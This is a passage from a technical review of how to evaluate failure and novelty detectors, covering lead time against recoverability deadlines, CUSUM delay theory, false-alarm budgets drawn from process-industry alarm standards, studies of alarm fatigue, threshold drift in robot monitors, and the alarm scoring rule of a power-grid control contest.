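| Time for the repair to start | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 55.8% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% |
| 1 s | 31.4% |
| Alarm ignored until the next scheduled decision | 34.0% |

With a one-second delay, the robot did worse when it acted on the alarm than when it ignored it. The irreversibility time u also depends on which repairs the researchers tried. A better repair would make u later and raise the timely detection rate without changing the detector, so two detectors can be compared only if the same response follows both alarms.

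Liu, Sun and colleagues compared ten detectors, nine of them with thresholds set to give false alarms in about 5% of normal episodes. The full CheckVLA monitor gave a timely alarm in 77.9% of disturbed episodes, with a typical effective lead of 13.2 steps (1.3 seconds). A version without access to the robot's commands gave a timely alarm in 48.6%, with a typical effective lead of 6.1 steps. This fits the earlier point that a detector should use the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings.

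This study also provides some of the best evidence that a threshold-free score can predict useful warnings. Ranking the ten detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, with each disturbance counted as one event, gives the same order as ranking them by timely detection for all but one of the 45 pairs. But six of the ten are versions of CheckVLA, and all ten faced the same simulated disturbances. The score also counted events, whereas the usual AUROC counts readings.

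As disturbances became more severe, detection improved but rescue was less often possible. The timely share rose from 71.2% for light disturbances to 82.0% for heavy ones, while the recoverable fraction fell from 90.4% to 42.1%.

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a robot arm that carries a loose object on a flat tray at top speed. Their deadline, t_stop, is the last moment at which an emergency stop still keeps the object on the tray. They found it by binary search, replaying each failed run with the stop at different moments until a stop at one step prevented the fall and a stop at the next did not. For a fall after 0.86 seconds, filmed at 30 frames a second, this takes about five replays. The search assumes that any earlier stop would also work, which may not hold if the stop itself can throw the object off. They did this in simulation and, with much more labor,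 on a real robot.

Both the irreversibility time and t_stop estimate the recoverability horizon, the last moment when an available intervention can still prevent the failure. CheckVLA explicitly subtracts the reaction time, but t_stop is the moment the stop takes place, so any delay between alarm and stop still has to be subtracted to get the deadline for the alarm.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after t_stop as a false positive. Listing late alarms separately is more useful to an operator, because a late alarm is still true and may limit the damage. Shangguan and colleagues also score timing by the ratio η, the alarm time divided by t_stop, and treat 1 as ideal. This favors the latest alarm that still comes in time, because stopping a fast robot wastes production time. In one example, a run that should have taken 1.2 seconds failed at 0.86 seconds. Slowing the arm as the predicted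 risk rose let it finish in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8.

Time saved gives the opposite result for the same alarm. If t_stop comes at the end of the run, an alarm 30% of the way through saves 70% of the time but has an η of only 0.3. A pump crew would want something between the two, because a few spare minutes help it check the alarm, and an alarm with an η of 1 would leave it no spare time.

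Choosing a detector by mean lead time would have led to the wrong choice in the PREFAIL experiments. The ten baselines, which learn from successful runs and flag departures from them, raised an alarm on every run, including all the successful ones. In the simulator their alarms came 8% to 27% of the way to t_stop, so they gave the longest lead times and caught every failure. PREFAIL's alarms came 92% to 96% of the way, and at least 96.7% of them were correct, compared with at most 38.9% for the baselines. PREFAIL had the advantage of being trained on failures of the same task with t_stop labeled, so the result does not rule out novelty detectors for this job.

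An evaluator can estimate r from drills, since nobody can repeatedly empty a town's tank to find the deadline. The estimate adds the time it takes to notice the alarm, work out the cause, reach the valve, close it, and wait for the level to stop falling. Using a slow drill, such as the slowest in ten, is safer than using the average, because many responses would take longer than average and come too late.

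### Alarms and failures that are hard to time

*No alarm.* A missed failure has no delay to average. The lander study counted a miss as 334 steps, the rest of the run, and ReAP's normalized detection time counts it as the full length of the run. The mean then depends on the length of the recording. With delays of 5, 8, 12 and 40 steps and one miss, the mean is 80 steps if the miss counts as 334 and 213 if it counts as 1,000, but the median is 12 either way. It is safer to report the number of misses and the median over all failures, treating misses as later than any alarm. If the detector misses more than half of the failures, there is no median, which is also informative.

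An alarm before the onset is a false alarm, even if a failure follows, because there is nothing to detect yet. CheckVLA treats such an episode as a failed detection and reports premature alarms separately. That suits a system in which the first alarm triggers an action immediately. At a pump station, the crew would check, find nothing and reset the alarm, so the evaluator can count one false alarm and then time the next new alarm after the onset. An alarm that has been on since 01:30 and is still on at 02:00 should not count as detecting the crack, because the crew has probably stopped paying attention to it.

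*An alarm that clears.* Suppose the detector flags one reading at 02:15 and nothing more until 02:50. The measured lead time is 45 minutes, but an operator who saw the alarm vanish may have done nothing. The evaluator can require several flagged readings in a row and time the alarm at the last of them. Requiring three readings at 30-second intervals delays the alarm by one minute and makes an alarm by chance much less likely. A random detector that flags 1% of readings had a 55% chance of an alarm in the 80 readings before the crew's deadline. Requiring three in a row reduces that chance to below 0.01%. Real scores are correlated from one reading to the next, so a real detector's false alarms would fall by less.

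*Unknown onset.* Lead time does not depend on the onset, so an evaluator with accurate failure times but vague onsets can still report it if they handle premature alarms another way, such as by ignoring alarms more than a day before the failure. For natural failures, Liu, Sun and colleagues had two people mark the first visible deviation and the last recoverable moment without seeing any detector scores. CheckVLA gave timely alarms in 70.4% of these 186 failures, compared with 77.9% of the injected ones. For a slow leak, two careful people may disagree about the onset by hours. The evaluator can then calculate the delay from both the earliest and the latest plausible onset and report both results. Using the time of an existing alarm as the onset would be circular, because that alarm's delay would then be zero.

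*A failure that the response prevented.* If the crew closes the valve at 02:35, the tank never runs dry, and the log has an alarm followed by no failure, exactly like a false alarm. The better the crew uses its warnings, the worse the detector looks. There are three ways around this:

- Run the detector in shadow mode, recording its alarms without acting on them. Liu, Qing and colleagues did this with ReAP on three real robot tasks. On a live plant it is acceptable only while the existing alarms still protect the equipment.
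- Save the simulator's state at the alarm and continue from it twice, once with the response and once without. With CheckVLA, a single repair rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded.
- Estimate the failure time from the physics. A tank that held 150 cubic meters at 02:35 and was losing 6 a minute would have been empty at 03:00.

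### Comparing delays at a fixed miss rate

As the lander study showed, delays can be compared only at matched error rates. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) made such a comparison for detectors of blocked rain gauges. A gauge clogged with dust reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so the detectors have to compare each gauge with its neighbors over several days.

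Tematelewo rejects AUROC because the aim is to find broken gauges early, and AUROC would treat each day as a separate case to classify. The study simulated blockages at 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya by setting a gauge's readings to zero from some day until the end of the year. It scored only the first alarm at each station. An alarm before the blockage, or at a healthy station, counted as false. A missed blockage counted as a delay until the end of the year.

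The study then set each detector to miss 5% of blocked gauges and plotted the share of its alarms that were false against its mean delay. This is an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. The table gives the lowest share of false alarms at four mean delays, for Oklahoma and then Kenya, when 5% of the gauges were blocked. The median filter flags gauges that stay at zero while their typical neighbor has rain. Kernel regression predicts a gauge's rainfall from its neighbors, giving the nearest the most weight. The mixture model predicts both the chance of rain and the amount from up to five nearby gauges. The table omits the study's fourth method, a joint Gaussian model.

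| Mean delay | Median filter | Kernel regression | Mixture model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days | 65% / 97% | 50% / 78% | 15% / not reached |
| 30 days | 22% / 87% | 3% / 45% | 0% / 15% |
| 60 days | 3% / 25% | 0% / 15% | 0% / 15% |
| 90 days | 0% / 20% | 0% / 15% | 0% / 7% |

An operator can use such a table to choose a detector. The network in Kenya already had a quarterly check against satellite data, with a delay of about 90 days, and every false alarm could send a technician on a wasted trip. Tematelewo therefore looked for detectors with at most 20% false alarms and a delay under 90 days. Within the 20% limit, the three detectors' shortest delays were 50, 16 and 10 days in Oklahoma, and 130, 70 and 20 days in Kenya. The detectors ranked in the same order on both networks, but their delays differed, much as Blakely found with the chemical simulator and the sodium loop.

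The mixture model's lead in the table was measured only on stations with nearly complete records. The model gives no score for a gauge if any of the gauge's chosen neighbors failed to report that day, which on a typical day rules out more than half of the network's models. An evaluator should therefore report how often a detector gives a score, and count a failure as missed if it happens while the detector gives none.

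### What a per-reading AUROC implies about delay

For one simple kind of fault, theory links AUROC to delay. Suppose a detector's score on normal readings follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fault raises the mean to δ and keeps it there. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, can then accumulate the evidence in its best form. For each score x it updates a running total:

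S = max(0, previous S + δx − δ²/2)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The added term is the logarithm of how much more likely the score is under the fault than in normal running. It averages −δ²/2 before the onset, which keeps the total near zero, and +δ²/2 afterwards. This second average is the information per sample, I. The total therefore needs about h/I readings to reach the limit.

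The limit follows from the number of false alarms the operator will accept. If γ is the required mean number of readings between false alarms, setting h to ln γ is enough, so

mean delay ≈ ln γ / I, with I = δ²/2

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector with the same γ can do better, to a first approximation, when the onset comes at the worst possible moment. The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer.

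With a reading every 30 seconds and one false alarm per 30 days, γ is 86,400 and ln γ is 11.4. The AUROC for single readings depends only on δ. The last column uses David Siegmund's finer approximation, which matters for small shifts.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUROC per reading | Delay by ln γ / I | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.92 | 6 readings, 3 min | 6 readings, 3 min |
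| 1 | 0.76 | 23 readings, 11 min | 19 readings, 10 min |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 91 readings, 45 min | 66 readings, 33 min |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 364 readings, 3 h | 221 readings, 1 h 50 min |

If a leak takes eight hours to empty the tank, a detector with an AUROC of 0.57 would give about five hours' warning even by the slower estimate, with one false alarm a month. The same detector would look almost useless in a benchmark table. The cracked main leaves 40 minutes, or 80 readings, between the onset and the crew's deadline. By the first-order formula, a steady shift with an AUROC of about 0.65 reduces the average delay to 40 minutes. A burst that leaves only five minutes needs an AUROC of about 0.86.

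The delay also depends on how the detector turns its scores into alarms. At an AUROC of 0.76, CUSUM takes about 11 minutes to catch a fault. Under the same limit on false alarms, a detector that responds to any single reading above a threshold must set that threshold at 4.2 standard deviations, and it takes 13 to 14 hours on average to catch the same fault.

The lead time also depends on when the high scores occur, as in the eight-reading example. Suppose a fault lasts an hour and raises 52% of the readings far above anything normal, while the other 48% look normal. The AUROC is again 0.76. If the high readings are scattered at random, the first one arrives within about a minute. If they all come at the end, the first arrives 29 minutes after the onset. An evaluator therefore can't work out the lead time from AUROC without also knowing how the fault's effect persists and how quickly the fault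 becomes a failure.

In this model, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so a stricter false-alarm limit adds fairly little delay. Going from one false alarm a month to one a year lengthens the average delay by about 22%, or two and a half minutes for the shift of one standard deviation.

The formula makes two assumptions that often fail on a real plant. The first is that the shift is steady and the detector knows its size. A leak grows, and CUSUM tuned for a large shift is slow to detect a small one. The second is that the score shifts at all. On the lunar lander, the score did no better than chance, so CUSUM had almost nothing to accumulate.

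The other assumption, that successive readings are independent, is the more serious problem. If each reading's random error has a correlation φ with the one before and the correlation fades steadily with time, the information per reading shrinks by the factor (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). At φ = 0.9, which is plausible for pressure readings 30 seconds apart, the factor is 1/19. The 11-minute delay then becomes about 3.6 hours, too late for the cracked main. Keeping the old limit would not safely restore the short delay, because correlated errors also push up the running total in normal operation, causing false alarms much more often than once a month. An evaluator therefore has to set the limit using long recordings of normal operation, with the readings in their original order, and measure the delay on faults in the same kind of data.

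## Measuring the load that false alarms put on operators

A short detection delay is of little use if the detector achieves it by raising frequent false alarms. Researchers usually report false alarms as a false-positive rate, but operators experience them as interruptions per shift.

### From a rate to a daily count

The first step in converting one into the other is a multiplication:

false flags per day = false-positive rate × decisions per day

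The pump station's detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, and a robot monitor that scores ten readings a second makes 864,000. The table gives false flags per day.

| False-positive rate | One pump station | Ten stations, one operator | Ten decisions a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 144 | 1,440 | 43,200 |
| 1% | 29 | 288 | 8,640 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 29 | 864 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 3 | 86 |

Readers can't calculate the load on operators from a published false alarm rate unless they know how often the detector decides. The 0.1% limit in Blakely's plant study is tolerable at one pump station but unworkable on a fast robot, where the detector decides much more often.

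At the pump station's sampling interval of 30 seconds, a limit of one false flag a day means a rate of 0.035%, and one a month means 0.0012%. Rates this low are hard to verify. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column, sampled at the same interval, and fitted a statistical monitor to 3,040 readings from normal operation, or about 25 hours of data. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile of such a set would rest on its three highest readings. Even if the readings were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere between one false flag every two days and seven a day, and the range is wider for correlated readings. Even after 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be one every ten days.

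The recording's contents matter as well as its length. Vyas and Mercangöz included operation at 70% and 85% of normal throughput, as well as random disturbances in temperature and steam pressure. A threshold fitted only to steady full-load operation would probably cause a false alarm whenever throughput was reduced.

### From flags to alarms

The 29 flagged readings in the 1% row may be 29 separate interruptions or one that lasts 15 minutes. Neighboring readings have similar scores, so flags tend to come in runs, and a detector usually raises far fewer alarms than flags. The number of alarms depends on how the evaluator groups the flags.

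Suppose the threshold is 10 and ten successive scores are 9, 11, 9, 12, 9, 11, 7, 6, 11 and 7.

| Grouping rule | Alarms |
| --- | --- |
| A new alarm each time the score reaches 10 | 4 |
| The alarm stays on until the score falls below 8 | 2 |
| As above, and alarms at most two readings apart count as one | 1 |

The second rule is called hysteresis, and it applies to the 22 process alarms in the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated. Without it, an alarm switches on and off repeatedly when its measurement is near the limit, which control engineers call chattering. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where one alarm went off 921 times in seven days. The plant averaged an alarm a minute, so this one made up about 9% of the total.

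*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) counts alarms this way on two industrial datasets: HAI, the partly simulated testbed mentioned earlier, and BATADAL, a water distribution system. The researchers' own detector checks readings against physical rules, such as that inflow should match the change in tank level, and its score is the worst violation in the last 30 steps. An alarm ends only when the score falls to a lower threshold, set at 75% to 88% of the one that started it. The researchers also joined alarms separated by short gaps, with the limit set at 6 to 10 steps, and dropped any alarm shorter than a minimum of 5 to 8 steps. They applied the same grouping to an autoencoder and to an isolation forest, which scores a reading by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

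| Detector | False alarms, HAI | Attacks caught, HAI | False alarms, BATADAL | Attacks caught, BATADAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical rules | 20 | 57% | 21 | 60% |
| Isolation forest | 328 | 98% | 127 | 100% |
| Autoencoder | 723 | 100% | 2 | 60% |

Kampourakis and colleagues report 4 false alarms for their detector on HAI, but that is the mean over five recordings, while they describe the other two detectors' figures as totals across all recordings. The comparable total appears to be 20. That is still far fewer than the others, but the detector misses about two in five attacks and takes 77 steps on average to catch the rest. The autoencoder had the most false alarms on HAI and the fewest on BATADAL, so a detector's false-alarm count on one plant is a poor guide to its count on another.

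Grouping can also make a detector look better than it is. An alarm that comes on at the start of the month and never clears counts as one false alarm, so the evaluator should report the share of time in alarm next to the number of alarms. This study counts any overlap with an attack as a detection, so the same alarm would be credited with detecting a later attack. Dropping short alarms delays the warning, by 3.5 minutes if an alarm must last eight readings taken 30 seconds apart.

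### What an AUROC of 0.95 means in flags per day

The bell-curve model used earlier to link AUROC to delay also links it to false alarms. Normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and novel scores have the same spread around a mean of δ. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x,

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

At a threshold t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the share of novel readings caught is 1 − Φ(t − δ).

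An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a δ of 2.33. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, which is well above the typical novel score, so the detector catches only 22% of novel readings. Catching 95% of them requires lowering the threshold to 0.68. The detector then flags 25% of normal readings (its FPR95), or about 710 false flags a day at the pump station.

| AUROC | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives | FPR95 | False flags a day when catching 95% |
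| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 43% | 1,250 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 25% | 710 |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 5% | 144 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 0.3% | 9 |

Most of the detectors compared in earlier sections score below 0.95 on hard faults, so they fall in the table's top rows or outside its range.

A detector that catches 22% of faulty readings may still catch a persistent fault quickly. If each reading of a burst main has an independent 22% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes after four or five readings on average, or about two minutes. But if one fault in five scores high throughout and the other four never do, the detector has the same AUROC and misses most faults no matter how long they last.

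Real scores rarely follow a bell curve either, so a catch rate derived from AUROC can be too low or too high. In the earlier example of a fault that sends 52% of its readings far above anything normal, the AUROC was only 0.76, but a detector could flag those readings with hardly any false alarms. More often, a few extreme normal scores push the threshold up, as the hard landing did on the lunar lander, and the detector catches less than the AUROC suggests. The evaluator should therefore measure the catch rate directly at the planned false-alarm rate.

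### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of readings that belong to a real fault (the base rate), d the share of those that the detector flags and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is tiny, f has to be tiny too for most flags to be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In its example, the share of flags that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. The example site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so p is 0.00002. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one normal record in 100,000, 66% of its flags are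 real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, the figure drops to 58%. If it wrongly flags one normal record in 1,000, the figure is about 2%, even with perfect detection.

False alarms still burden operators in computer security. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

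Alarms are easier for a plant to count than readings. Suppose a pump station has four failures a year and the detector gives a useful warning of all four.

| False alarms | Number a year | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three a day | 1,095 | 0.4% |
| One a day | 365 | 1% |
| One a week | 52 | 7% |
| One a month | 12 | 25% |
| One every three months | 4 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as rare as the failures themselves.

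Axelsson raises the objection that the base rate in this kind of calculation depends on the unit counted. A detector that looks for an impostor using someone's account has far more than ten records to work with. Similarly, a leak that develops over a day affects 2,880 readings, so a detector has many chances to detect it. Counting whole alarms against whole failures, as in the table, avoids most of this problem. It does not settle how to count an alarm that correctly reports unusual conditions when nothing goes wrong, such as a heatwave that the controller copes with. The operator has nothing to do in response, so the alarm counts as false when measuring load.

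False alarm rates this low need not make a detector too slow to be useful. For CUSUM with independent readings and a steady shift of one standard deviation, reducing false alarms from three a day to one every three months lengthens the average detection delay from about 7 minutes to about 12.

### How many alarms a control room can take

Process industries have worked on alarm load for decades and have published limits. The three main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association; ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation; and IEC 62682, the international standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists their targets in one table. The main targets are below.

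| Measure | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms left on for an extended period, such as a day | under 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, typically more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The average allowance of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess the situation, act, and see the process respond. That is 144 alarms a day. One novelty detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores produces the same number of false flags, so it would use up the whole allowance if each flag sounded a separate alarm.

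These targets are upper limits for all alarms on the console combined. Ten pump stations at a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 29 flags a day, a fifth of the daily limit. The daily average also hides bursts of alarms with a shared cause. A heatwave beyond the training range would set off the detectors at all ten stations within minutes, reaching the ten-minute limit without any pump or tank alarms.

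Sources differ slightly on the limits. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes the peak of ten to IEC and ISA and gives EEMUA's figure as 20, while Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says EEMUA allows fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The IChemE table uses the third edition of EEMUA 191, from 2013, but the fourth, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024. The targets suit large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller sites to adjust them.

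Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that effective alarms depend on choosing the right ones, not on hitting a target count. The definition of an alarm supports this. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines it as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A message that the readings look unusual does not qualify as an alarm, and belongs on a trend display, until someone has decided what the crew should do about it, such as switching the pumps back to their default rules.

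An evaluator can use these limits to set a false-alarm budget, the maximum number of false alarms allowed per day or shift, before comparing detectors. One contest for power-grid controllers has a similar attention budget, and each alarm uses up part of it.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

Two industrial accidents are the usual evidence of what happens without an alarm budget. According to HSE, staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) counts 275 active alarms in the last 11 minutes, 87% of them high priority, while EEMUA recommends that only 5% should be. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 in one 12-hour shift during an incident.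 HPOG says that they had little choice but to ignore them. Their ordinary load was only two to three times the guideline average, so operators can reach that point without an extreme number of alarms. Both accidents had several causes, and neither can show how much the alarms contributed.

Experiments better isolate what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms respond to the next one late or not at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the participants answered alarms roughly as often as they were real, and most of the others answered all or none.

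With one false alarm a week, a pump crew that behaved that way would answer about 7% of alarms. The detector warned about four failures a year, and the crew would act on one of those warnings every three or four years. This estimate extrapolates well below the 25% that the experiment tested, and a crew protecting a tank has more at stake than a volunteer. But it shows why the timely detection rate from a recording can be much higher than the rate an operator achieves.

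Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems*, made the base-rate argument for cars three years before Axelsson made it for computers. Collisions are so rare that even a very sensitive warning system gives mostly false alarms. They recommend that designers set the threshold using the probability that an alarm is real, as well as the usual detection and false-alarm rates. The paper is an analysis, not an experiment, so it gives no figure for how credible an alarm has to be.

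In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 results from 20 studies in which people worked with an aid that was sometimes wrong, and fitted a line relating how much the aid helped to how reliable it was. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, the figure that people quote most. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when the workload was high, apparently because busy people relied on the aid to save attention for other tasks.

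The 70% reliability figure from laboratory studies of automated aids does not carry over directly to novelty detectors. In those studies, reliability generally means how often the aid is right, and faults are common enough for participants to meet several in an hour. A pump detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is right on 99.9% of normal readings, but if the pump fails four times a year and each false flag sounds separately, only about 0.4% of the detector's alarms are real. An evaluator who quotes the 70% figure should say whether it refers to the share of normal readings the detector gets right or the share of its alarms that are real.

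The strongest evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined recorded aircraft tracks around 495 alerts that two planes might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with higher false alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts or that they responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

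The air traffic controllers could check alerts against the planes on their screens, which probably explains the difference from the laboratory. A pump operator with a pressure trend on the screen can similarly judge whether a main has burst. Novelty alarms are harder to check because the detector is meant to notice unusual combinations of readings that each look ordinary. Even at the worst of these centers, about 40% of alerts were true, a share that the pump station would reach only with about one false alarm every two months.

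Axelsson reviewed older studies of plant operators and thought most people would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. The controllers are a counterexample, but security analysts fit this view better. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with overload by suppressing whole classes of alerts or looking only at those with a high severity score, which leaves gaps that attackers can exploit.

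At the pump station, the need to keep alarms credible therefore limits false alarms much more tightly than workload does. The control-room guideline allows 144 alarms a day, while matching the record of those air traffic centers would mean fewer than ten false alarms a year. A sensible limit for one detector is far closer to the second figure unless operators can check an alarm at a glance.

### Thresholds set in calm conditions

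The evaluator has to set the threshold on past data, whatever the budget, and the plant then changes. ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change. The most extreme case so far came from the SWaT water testbed, where thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal readings flagged about 80%.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured false alarms in a simulation of a robot arm doing household tasks. A monitor that predicts failed attempts first received 200 episodes in unchanged conditions, 140 to train it and 60 to set its threshold. Conditions then changed every 60 episodes without notice. The light dimmed, objects changed color, the camera moved, or the gripper lost friction. In one condition, called compound drift, the light and the objects changed together. The target was a false alarm on 10% of successful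 episodes.

The researchers tested an existing monitor called SAFE, which keeps the alarm limits set at the start. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%, depending on the set of tasks. Their own monitor adjusts its threshold τ after every successful episode:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (1 if the alarm sounded, otherwise 0, minus 0.1)

Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the adjustments balance when one success in ten sets off an alarm. This kept the overall false alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% for each set of tasks, but under compound drift the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. A robot that successfully completes 300 tasks a day would then have 57 to 111 false alarms, instead of the 30 expected at a 10% rate.

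The method learns only from successes, and the robot failed 45% to 78% of its attempts under compound drift. At the highest failure rate, a block of 60 episodes has only 13 successes, probably too few for the threshold to catch up. The rule's mathematical guarantee doesn't help here, because it only keeps the average false-alarm rate within 21/N of the target after N successes. That margin is 0.02 after 1,000 successes, but after 13 it is greater than 1, which is no limit at all. Evaluators should therefore report false alarms separately for each condition, or at least for the worst week, because a yearly average can hide a month in which the detector was unusable.

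When Jadhav and colleagues adjusted the threshold after failed episodes as well as successful ones, correct alarms raised it along with false ones. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failing episodes, compared with 94% when they adjusted it only after successes.

A pump station would have trouble applying even the success-only rule. A failure that the crew prevents looks like a false alarm in the log, so an automatic rule would raise the threshold each time. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for robots, since stopping an episode hides how it would have ended. To prevent this, someone at the station would have to record after each alarm whether there was a real fault, and with a few alarms a year the threshold would adapt very slowly.

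The number of calibration runs limits tests on real equipment too. A second test used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, but the researchers had only five runs for setting the threshold. Five runs are too few to set a 10% false-alarm rate, because the smallest rate they can resolve is about one in six. The researchers therefore aimed for 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

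Moving the threshold also can't help a detector that no longer separates good runs from bad ones. When the robots switched to a new task, the fixed monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which means that at any threshold it flagged good runs nearly as often as bad ones. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after each run raised the AUROC to 0.66. The refitted monitor had scored 0.56 before the switch, though, so an evaluator who tested only before the switch would pick the fixed monitor.

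## Scoring rules that reward early warning and charge for false alarms

Lowering the threshold makes the true alarm come earlier but also lets in more false ones. An evaluator can set a limit on false alarms and compare lead times within it, as Tematelewo did for the rain gauges. Several groups have instead written scoring rules that combine lead time and false alarms into one number. This makes detectors easy to rank, but whoever wrote the rule has already decided how many false alarms an early warning is worth.

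### A contest in which alarms use up attention

The scoring rule closest to practice in a working control room comes from a 2021 contest, which *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes. The contest is part of a series that RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the controllers that came out of the series.

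Each entrant submits a controller that runs a simulated grid for a week at a time, in five-minute steps. A program called the opponent disconnects one power line for two to eight hours about once a day. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which can overload neighboring lines. The run ends in a blackout as soon as any demand goes unmet.

In the 2021 edition, the controller could also send an alarm when it had little confidence in its actions, naming one of three areas of the grid. The alarm had no effect in the simulation, but the organizers scored it as a call for a human operator to take over. The entrants based their alarms on predicted overloads, not novelty, but the timing part of the rule uses only the times of the alarms and the blackout, so it would also work for a novelty detector.

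The organizers modeled the operator's attention as a budget that never exceeds 3:

- An alarm costs 1, and the controller can send one only if the budget is at least 1.
- Each five-minute step without an alarm adds 1.5/288, or 1.5 a day.

A controller can therefore send three alarms in quick succession and must then wait 16 hours for the next. In the long run it can send about 1.5 a day.

At the end of the week the controller gets an alarm score. It is 100 if there was no blackout and −200 if there was a blackout without a valid alarm. An alarm is valid if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues reason that an operator with less than ten minutes has no time to study the problem, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. With a lead time of L minutes, a valid alarm earns

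score = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If there are several valid alarms, the best one counts. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

### The formula and the published scores

If an alarm comes 45 minutes before the blackout and names the wrong area, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 10/25) × 0.67, or about 40 points. But in Marot and colleagues' list of scores for the two best controllers, an alarm with that lead time earns 56.

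The code of Grid2Op, the simulator behind the contest, probably explains the difference. It includes a reward for training controllers to send alarms, in which RTE squares the distance from the best time:

score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − L) / 25)²) × F

The training reward also halves the score for an alarm in the wrong area, while the contest deducts a third, so the reward differs from the contest's scorer. But the squared curve with F = 2/3 reproduces every published score for a valid alarm in the wrong area.

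| Lead time | Printed formula, wrong area | Squared formula, wrong area | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 min | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 min | 27 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 min | 67 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 min | 54 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 min | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The squared version is more forgiving of alarms that miss the best time by 10 or 15 minutes.

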